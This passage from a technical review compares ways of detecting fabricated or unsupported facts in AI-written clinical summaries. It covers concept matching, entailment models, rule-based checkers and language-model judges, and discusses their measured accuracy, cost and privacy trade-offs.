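It also introduces new mistakes, mainly because the program has to determine how far a negation extends. In "denies chest pain, now short of breath", a program that marks everything up to the end of the sentence as absent will wrongly flag a summary that mentions the breathlessness. A program that stops after five words may make the opposite error and treat the swelling as present in "denies chest pain, palpitations, fainting, nausea or leg swelling". ConText reduces such errors by stopping at words like "but", though hurried notes often leave these words out.

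Some terms have a negation built in. "Afebrile" means "without fever" and can have its own code. If the record uses "afebrile" and the summary uses "no fever", the program may compare the concept "afebrile" with a negated "fever" and find no match.

Long records are also harder to check because the patient's condition changes. Suppose a woman denies chest pain when she is admitted on Monday and reports it on Thursday. If the program accepts a statement when any note records the symptom as present, it will miss the error in a summary that says she had chest pain on admission. If it requires every note to agree, it will flag a correct statement that she developed chest pain during her stay.

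The certainty of a diagnosis can also change. A doctor may write "possible pneumonia" on the first day and "continue antibiotics" after an X-ray confirms it. A summary that says "pneumonia" is correct, but the program may find only "possible pneumonia" in the notes.

### Storing details with each concept

A program can also store each concept with its attributes, such as dose, value, date, body side and the person it concerns. The record of the 72-year-old woman would contain "furosemide, 40 mg, daily" instead of only "furosemide". The summary's "furosemide, 80 mg" would not match, so the check would find all four false facts. It would also catch the altered creatinine, a fracture on the wrong side and a mother's cancer that the summary assigns to her daughter.

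As with broader and narrower codes, the program should allow a summary to omit a dose but not to add one, such as the 1,000 mg of metformin. The rule should be stricter for negation, uncertainty and whom a fact is about, because leaving out "possible" or "mother" changes the meaning.

Each attribute adds another chance of an extraction error. Suppose a tool identifies each attribute correctly 95% of the time and a concept has four attributes. If the errors are independent, the tool gets all four right 81% of the time in one text and 66% of the time in both the record and the summary. Many of the resulting mismatches would be false alarms.

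Different numbers can also describe the same thing, such as two 40 mg tablets and a total dose of 80 mg. Laboratories in the United States usually report creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, while those in much of Europe usually use micromoles per litre, so the same result can appear as 1.3 or about 115. The program has to convert such values before comparing them.

Records contain many correct values for the same test or drug. A hospital patient may have a creatinine test every day, and if one result is 1.5, a program that accepts any recorded value will accept a false baseline of 1.5. If doctors raised a patient's furosemide to 80 mg for two days and then returned to 40 mg, the program might accept 80 mg as the dose at discharge. To avoid these errors, the program has to identify which value the summary refers to and when that value applied.

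Information about time is hard to extract, even for language models. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation (2026)* describes a model that labelled whether sentences in radiology reports referred to change over time. It made errors in 103 of 1,975 sentences. The researchers classed 30 of these as true errors, and in 28 the model had overlooked an implicit time word such as "old". Most of the others were inconsistent labels for sentences that the model could not interpret without an earlier report.

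The same model also labelled how diseases had progressed. Of 27 true errors in that task, 8 came from missing an uncertain statement and 7 from labelling a new finding as worsening. In 4 cases, the model failed to apply a severity term to a neighbouring finding in a long sentence. Mistakes like these would cause false alarms or misses in a check that compares attributes.

*CliniCIRCA (2026)* shows a similar weakness in a system that builds timelines from mental health notes. Human reviewers found 608 timing errors in the timelines for 52 notes, and a language model acting as judge found 602, but the judge often flagged different errors. It missed 169 of the 175 cases in which reviewers found an overly specific time for a medicine taken before admission or for a demographic fact.

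### Linking concepts with relations

Attributes cannot easily show how two medical concepts relate. A program can store this information as relation triples, each made up of two concepts and the relation between them. For example, "azithromycin for pneumonia" becomes (azithromycin, treats, pneumonia). If the summary says the patient took azithromycin to prevent MAC, the program looks for (azithromycin, prevents, MAC) among the triples from the notes and does not find it, even if the notes mention both concepts.

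Comparing triples could also reveal false explanations, such as the claim that the man in the VeriFact example was put on a ventilator because of septic shock. The record could mention both the ventilator and the shock, in which case only the link between them would be wrong.

In the worked example, triples find the same four false facts as attributes do. They would find more than attributes if the summary also said that the woman took furosemide for hypertension. That statement is plausible, since furosemide can lower blood pressure, and both concepts are in her record, but the program would flag it because the record does not link them.

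The program would also flag "furosemide for leg swelling", which is probably true. The doctors recorded starting the drug but left out the reason because another clinician could easily guess it. Notes often leave such links unstated or put the two parts in different sentences, where an extractor may not connect them. Checking triples can therefore flag reasonable inferences, as concept overlap does with "heart failure", and may do so more often because summaries tend to explain how events are related.

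Relations also vary in wording. "Swelling improved with furosemide" and "furosemide reduced the swelling" mean the same thing, but an extractor may produce triples with different relations and with the two concepts in a different order. The program can map the relations to a short standard list or compare them by similarity, which requires another matching threshold.

Even a complete set of triples would not show that "Rest - as per assessment" was out of date, because the copied sentence and its source would produce the same triples. The program would need to connect the advice with later notes about the patient's decline and detect the conflict. Some detectors attempt this by using a language model to check whole claims against the record.

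## How the score compares with clinicians' judgements and other detectors

A detector that checks whole claims should catch errors that don't show up in a list of concepts. Researchers usually test this against clinicians' judgements in one of two ways, both of which can make a detector look better than it is. They measure how closely the detector's scores follow the number of errors clinicians found (correlation), or they count how many of those errors it flags (detection accuracy).

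### Correlation with clinicians' error counts

Adams and colleagues studied 29 Longformer summaries containing 245 sentences. For each sentence, they calculated the share of elements that clinicians had marked as faulty. They then scored the sentences with several automatic metrics and calculated the Pearson correlation between each metric's scores and that share. Ignoring the sign, a correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

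| Metric | What it measures | Correlation with any error |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Whether the notes imply the sentence | .453 |
| Word coverage | Share of the sentence's words that also occur in the notes | .457 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of word vectors in the sentence and the notes | .482 |
| CTC | Share of words that a trained model classes as fake | .507 |
| BARTScore | How probable a language model finds the sentence, given the notes | .539 |
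| Distilled metric | A prediction of the average of several metrics | .564 |

Word coverage, which only counts copied words, did about as well as an entailment model. BARTScore was the best existing metric. The researchers built a distilled metric by scoring a larger set of generated sentences with several metrics, averaging the results and training a small model to predict the average. Combining the distilled metric with word coverage raised its correlation to .573, compared with .547 for the best single metric combined with coverage, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .081).

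None of these correlations is high. Squaring them shows that word coverage accounts for 21% of the variation and the distilled metric for 32%. With only 245 sentences, each correlation could easily be off by about .1.

Word coverage's results also varied widely by type of error, which the overall figure does not show. It gave some warning of elements that were not in the notes (a correlation of .391), little of incorrect details (.249) and almost none of missing details (.021). The other metrics were also poor at detecting missing details. CTC did best on elements that were not in the notes and entailment did best on incorrect details, which suggests that a hospital should choose a detector based on the errors it most wants to find.

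A correlation doesn't show how many errors a reviewer would catch. It gives a wrong dose the same weight as failing to mention a walking aid, so two metrics with the same correlation could miss very different numbers of dangerous errors.

Word coverage is similar to concept overlap, but it counts every word, including "with" and "patient", and can't match synonyms. Both methods ignore how the parts of a summary relate to each other, so concept overlap, like word coverage, would probably detect invented facts better than other errors, but the figures for word coverage don't apply to it.

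### Why copying inflates the correlations

The Longformer copied most of its words from the notes, and a copied sentence is usually true. A metric can therefore predict errors fairly well by measuring how much the model copied, without assessing whether its statements are true. Adams and colleagues found that the metrics most closely related to copying tended to agree best with the clinicians. Training three of the metrics on clinical text weakened their link with copying, and their average correlation with the clinicians' judgements fell from .501 to .468.

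The advantage shrank when the researchers looked only at the quarter of sentences with the least copying. In this group, the correlation for the standard version of BARTScore was .30, compared with .539 overall, while the two versions trained on hospital notes reached .42 and .43. The correlation for word coverage fell most steeply. In text that paraphrases its source, a new word may be a synonym, a reasonable inference or an invention, and counting words can't distinguish them. Part of the decline may be statistical, because selecting sentences by coverage narrows the range of coverage scores, and the group contained only about 60 sentences.

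Concept overlap would also benefit from copying, since every concept in a copied sentence has a match. It should lose less accuracy on paraphrased text because a terminology lists many synonyms, but the study did not test this. Newer language models generally paraphrase more than the Longformer did, so .457 probably overstates how well word coverage would work on their summaries.

### Tests of concept matching itself

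Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Text Summarization*, tested a concept score, MEDCON, against physicians' preferences. Ten physicians compared GPT-4's summaries of radiology reports, patients' questions and progress notes with summaries by human experts. For each pair, they chose the summary with less false information and indicated how strongly they preferred it. Of the four metrics in the study, MEDCON and BERTScore correlated best with these preferences, but only at about 0.2.

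This correlation is weak evidence about whether MEDCON can detect fabrications, because MEDCON ignores the record and compares the generated summary with a reference, here the human expert's summary. The evidence is weaker still because the researchers correlated the similarity of the two summaries with the strength of the physician's preference, regardless of which summary the physician preferred. Two identical summaries would have a MEDCON score of 100 and a preference of 0. The result therefore shows that pairs with fewer shared concepts tended to differ more in correctness, but not that MEDCON could identify the wrong summary. In one case, the human expert had wrongly listed a urinary tract infection. GPT-4 correctly left it out, and the difference would have lowered its MEDCON score.

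Seethakantha and colleagues came closer to a direct test. Besides MedCAT, they prompted a language model to read the source and the draft and mark unsupported text. Clinicians found 22 hallucinations in the drafts revised with this detector and 25 in those revised with MedCAT.

Revision with MedCAT left more unsupported conditions, procedures and medications than revision with the prompted detector (11 compared with 7), although MedCAT should be good at detecting these. It left fewer contradictions (1 compared with 5), although a concept check should miss most of them. Chance could explain these differences. The counts also depend on how well the model revised its drafts, since a model can correct a contradiction that the detector never flagged.

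Training on MedCAT-guided revisions nearly halved the original model's hallucinations. When the researchers repeated the training with two smaller models, hallucinations fell from 26 to 13 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 15 to 13 in Gemma 3 4B, although only one clinician counted them. A concept check may therefore be a useful training signal even if a language model detects hallucinations better.

### Entailment models

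An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the invented case of the 72-year-old woman, "Denies chest pain" contradicts "She had chest pain", although both contain the same concept. No sentence in her record implies or contradicts "She was treated with warfarin", so that statement is unsupported.

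SummaC, a widely used method, applies such a model in three steps:

1. It splits the summary and the source into sentences.
2. It pairs each summary sentence with each source sentence and calculates how strongly the source sentence implies it.
3. It takes the best score for each summary sentence, or combines the scores with a small network trained on human judgements.

SummaC works with one source sentence at a time, so, like a concept check, it can't combine the findings that together suggest the woman's heart failure. It has the same problem with a summary sentence that combines facts from several notes.

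Most entailment models are trained on everyday text, but Adams and colleagues also tried one trained on MedNLI, a set of clinician-labelled sentence pairs with premises from hospital notes. Its correlation with the clinicians' error rate was .450, almost the same as the .453 of SummaC, which was trained on news. Training on clinical sentence pairs is apparently not enough on its own to improve the correlation.

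### Checking a summary claim by claim

A sentence such as "Treated with furosemide 80 mg and warfarin" contains two kinds of error. Claim-level checking, as in *VeriFact* (Chung et al.), separates them by judging each claim against passages retrieved from the record.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) uses a recent open model, Gemma 4 31B, to label each claim as supported, contradicted or not in the context. In the woman's summary, it would label the furosemide dose as contradicted and the warfarin as not in the context. The researchers also assess factual accuracy separately by searching 346,691 passages of medical text for evidence on claims that the supplied reference neither supports nor contradicts. Such a search could confirm that furosemide reduces swelling, but not that this woman took it.

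BN, Shing and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with older metrics in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*. Natural hallucinations are rare and unpredictable, so the researchers created some by changing the source instead of the summary. They used doctor-patient conversations and the matching clinical notes from ACI-BENCH. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the facts in each note, and the researchers chose *N* of them to remove. The model then rewrote the conversation without those facts. If it removed every reference to knee pain, for example, the unchanged note now contained an unsupported symptom. Medical scribes checked the 570 altered conversations and corrected an average of 0.75 lines in each.

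A good detector should find more hallucinations as *N* rises, so the researchers measured the correlation between its output and *N* on a dataset they called Leave-N-Out. They also had scribes count the errors in notes written by four language models, to see whether the results held for natural errors.

| Detector | Correlation, removed facts | Correlation, natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | .08 | .12 |
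| BERTScore | .01 | .16 |
| AlignScore (entailment) | .15 | .06 |
| SummaC, best-score version (entailment) | .20 | .05 |
| FENICE (claims and entailment) | .45 | .10 |
| One prompt that asks for a count of hallucinations | .34 | .19 |
| One prompt that asks for a list of unsupported facts | .13 | .23 |
| Facts from the note, checked by a language model against the full conversation | .22 | .16 |
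| Facts from both texts, matched by general vectors | .43 | .32 |
| Facts from both texts, matched by biomedical vectors | .42 | .37 |
| Facts from both texts, matched by a language model | .43 | .36 |

FENICE had the highest correlation on the removed facts but performed very poorly on natural errors. Natural errors may change only part of a fact, whereas the artificial errors were made by removing whole facts from the source. A detector that does well on artificial errors may therefore perform worse in practice.

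The methods that extracted facts from both texts performed much better. Matching the facts by vectors, with a similarity threshold of 0.75, worked about as well as matching them with a language model. This is encouraging for concept overlap, which follows nearly the same steps. But the extracted items were whole facts, such as "Patient has hypertension", and a language model had to extract them. Matching by vectors may also miss small changes, such as a creatinine of 1.5 instead of 1.3, and removing facts does not test for this.

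Searching the full conversation gave worse results than comparing two lists of facts, even though extraction can remove useful context. BN and colleagues suggest that the lists worked better because they give the model less text to search. Adams and colleagues saw a similar effect in hospital notes. Their metrics had an average correlation of .46 with clinicians' judgements when given about one relevant source sentence, but only .09 when given as much of the full notes as the metrics could process.

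In the natural-error results, the estimates for the best methods are uncertain by about .1, so their ranking means little. The researchers also counted inferences as errors, along with hallucinations and misunderstandings, which penalises a detector that accepts a reasonable diagnosis.

### A checker built from rules

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* describes a checker that doesn't use a language model. It extends concept overlap with details that a list of concepts loses. The checker turns the summary and the record into statements, each made up of a medical concept, an attribute, a value and a time. For each statement in the summary, it finds the most similar statement in the record and applies a set of rules. The rules test whether the two statements agree on negation, numbers and the order of events, whether the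 summary describes states that can't occur together, and whether it omits something that should be there, such as antibiotics for pneumonia. A statement that fails any rule counts as unsupported.

On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, the checker had a precision of .890 and a recall of .823. These results are good, but they measure how well it recognises *supported* statements. A fabrication check has to find the unsupported ones, and readers can use the paper's other figures to calculate how well it did that.

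| | Checker: supported | Checker: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Actually supported | 2,340 | 502 |
| Actually unsupported | 288 | 656 |

The checker caught 656 of 944 unsupported statements, or 69%. Of its 1,158 flags, 57% were right. Its overall accuracy was 79%, but a program that approved every statement would have scored 75%, because three-quarters of the statements were supported. When most statements are supported, a checker can therefore have high overall accuracy and still be poor at detecting errors.

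Even the 69% may be too high, because clinicians reviewed the extracted statements before the test. In everyday use, without this review, extraction errors would affect the rules' results. It is also unclear how a quarter of the statements could be unsupported when two clinicians judged 97 of the 104 summaries accurate.

The researchers removed one rule at a time to see how much each contributed. Removing the numerical rule had the largest effect, lowering precision to .747 and recall to .656. The fall in precision makes sense, but recall should not have fallen, because a statement must pass every rule and removing one should let more supported statements through. The paper doesn't explain this, so its estimates of how much each rule matters are doubtful.

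### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge a whole summary from written instructions, without first splitting it into claims. Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) tested two small open models as judges in *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*. Six other models had each summarised 30 patient records for radiologists, and experts rated the 180 summaries on six criteria.

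BERTScore agreed with the experts slightly better than the stronger judge, Mistral Small, did. For relevance, which the researchers treat as an overall measure of quality, the correlation with the experts was .610 for BERTScore and .585 for Mistral Small. BERTScore had the advantage of comparing each summary with a clinician's reference summary, which a hospital would not normally have.

For hallucinations, the correlations were only .226 for BERTScore and .217 for the judge. Experts found hallucinations in 9 of one model's 30 summaries, and the two judges identified only two of them. In another case, the judge missed a body temperature of 39.0 °C where the record gave 36.6 °C. Sometimes it flagged an error but lowered the wrong score. For example, it flagged the phrase "serious condition" as unsupported by the source but deducted the points for grammar and terminology, so the hallucination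 score did not reflect the error.

*CARE* reports much better results with a stronger model and a different procedure. GPT-5 mini rates each summary sentence five times as supported, partly supported or unsupported. The program averages the ratings and flags sentences below a cut-off calibrated on labelled documents. On 46 documents that clinicians had checked, it flagged 88% of the sentences they considered hallucinated.

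The program also raises a fair number of false alarms. In summaries of hospital stays from MIMIC, 6.1% of sentences contained a hallucination. The program flagged 13.5% of sentences and caught 86% of the hallucinations, so roughly 39% of its flags were right. GPT-5 supplied the labels for this larger test, and GPT-5 mini may miss some of the same hallucinations, so the comparison with clinicians is better evidence despite its small size.

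The gap between two errors in nine and 88% shows that language-model judges can perform very differently. The models, instructions and cut-offs all differed. Instructions alone can have a large effect, as *Beyond Literal Summarization* found when its literal judge reported almost four times as many hallucinations as its inference-aware one. A hospital therefore needs to test a judge with the same model, instructions and cut-off that it will use in practice.

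### Cost, repeatability, privacy and explanation

Accuracy is only one reason to choose a detector. The table compares the others.

| Detector | Computing | Same result each time | Can run inside the hospital | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept overlap | Low | Yes | Yes | The unmatched concept |
| Rule-based checker | Fairly low | Yes | Yes | The rule that failed and the closest statement in the record |
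| Entailment model | Moderate | Yes | Yes | A score and the closest source sentence |
| Local language model | High | Usually, with fixed settings | Yes | A written reason |
| Commercial language model | High, with a fee | Often not | Usually not | A written reason |

The amount of computing depends heavily on the length of the texts. One of the *CARE* datasets has discharge summaries of about 36 sentences and source records of about 359. An entailment model that compared every pair would need nearly 13,000 comparisons per summary, and a judge that rated each sentence five times would give about 180 ratings. In the study by Vasilev and colleagues, a summary took an average of 25 seconds to generate, while the two judges took 85 and 200 seconds to assess it on the same hardware. A concept check processes each text once and then compares two lists of codes.

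Concept overlap produces the same score every time if the software and terminology stay the same, which makes it easy to audit. GPT-5 mini gave the same rating in all five attempts for between 63% and 90% of sentences, depending on the dataset. Averaging the ratings reduces this variation but doesn't correct any errors the model makes consistently. A commercial provider may also replace the model, and the hospital would then have to repeat its tests.

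Privacy may rule out some of the best judges. Vasilev and colleagues chose small local models because data-protection laws restrict the use of commercial ones with patient records, and no tool can guarantee complete anonymisation. Some hospitals can arrange a protected commercial service, but others will have to run everything on their own computers. In *CARE*, local detectors, including a small language model and entailment models, could reach the same limit on missed errors only by flagging more sentences, so keeping the data in the hospital took more of the reviewers' time.

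Concept overlap gives the results that are easiest to explain, because a reviewer who sees "warfarin: not found in the record" knows what to look for. But it gives no information about errors it misses. A judge can quote "denies chest pain" from the record, which is more helpful if its explanation is right. The misplaced comments about grammar show why a reviewer needs to see the quoted evidence as well as the verdict.

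### Concept overlap as a first filter

These strengths and weaknesses suggest using a concept check first and a slower detector afterwards. *HalluCXR* (2026) uses this design for chest X-ray reports that AI models write from images. A program first searches all 15,408 reports for key findings, accounting for negation, and compares the findings with a standard set of labels for each X-ray. A language model then receives the labels, the radiologist's report and the generated text, and classifies the type and severity of each hallucination.

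The first layer had a precision of .976 and a recall of .943 against 250 human annotations. The task is easier than checking a discharge summary because chest X-rays have a short list of standard findings and the correct labels are already available. The judge's severity ratings were within one point of the human ratings in 97.1% of cases, but the scale has only three points, so this shows little more than that the judge rarely confused the mildest errors with the most serious.

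For clinical summaries, the most important choice is whether to have a language model check the statements that pass the concept check as well as those it flags. Sending only the flagged statements takes the least computing and lets the model dismiss false alarms, such as reasonable inferences, but it can't recover unsupported facts that the concept check missed.

Having the judge check every statement can catch far more errors than having it check only those flagged by the concept check. In the study by Adams and colleagues, about 21% of the faulty elements were inventions. Suppose the concept check flags 90% of inventions and no other errors, and the judge detects 80% of the errors it is given, independently of the concept check. If the judge receives only flagged statements, the two stages together catch about 15% of all errors. If it receives everything and a flag from either stage is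 enough, they catch about 84%. The 90% and 80% are hypothetical, and a real judge would probably do worse on missing details, but the first design can never catch more than the 21% of errors that are inventions.

A fuller design for the 72-year-old woman's summary could work as follows:

1. The concept check compares the summary with everything the model received. It finds no match for "warfarin" or "heart failure".
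2. The program sends the unmatched drug straight to the reviewer. A language model looks for findings that support the unmatched diagnosis and marks it as an inference if it finds enough.
3. For each matched concept, the program collects the sentences in the record that mention it. The model compares "She had chest pain" with "Denies chest pain", and "furosemide 80 mg" with "furosemide 40 mg daily".
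4. The reviewer sees each doubtful claim beside the relevant sentence from the record.

Claims without a medical concept, such as an invented six weeks in a sling, need a separate search by ordinary words.

This design still uses a language model for most of the summary, so it saves less computation than the design that uses the least. It saves computation by giving the model a few relevant sentences instead of the whole record. The program can also have an obviously faulty draft rewritten before the more compute-intensive stage.

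Some evidence suggests that a simple overlap measure can improve a more complex detector. When Adams and colleagues averaged word coverage with the MedNLI entailment model, the correlation with the clinicians' error rate rose from .450 to .535, which was higher than either metric achieved alone. The best combination, word coverage with BARTScore and the distilled metric, reached .583. Concept overlap might help in the same way, but these combinations did not include it.

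Their results also suggest caution about using concepts to choose the evidence. One of their methods gave each metric every source sentence that shared a UMLS concept with the summary sentence, about 15 sentences on average. The metrics' average correlation was .36 with this method and .46 when one or two sentences were chosen by shared words. A program that collects evidence by concept should therefore narrow it down before passing it on.

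It can also narrow the evidence too far, because the single best match for an outdated laboratory result is that same result. For laboratory values and drug doses, the second stage needs every dated mention, even though the extra text makes its task harder.
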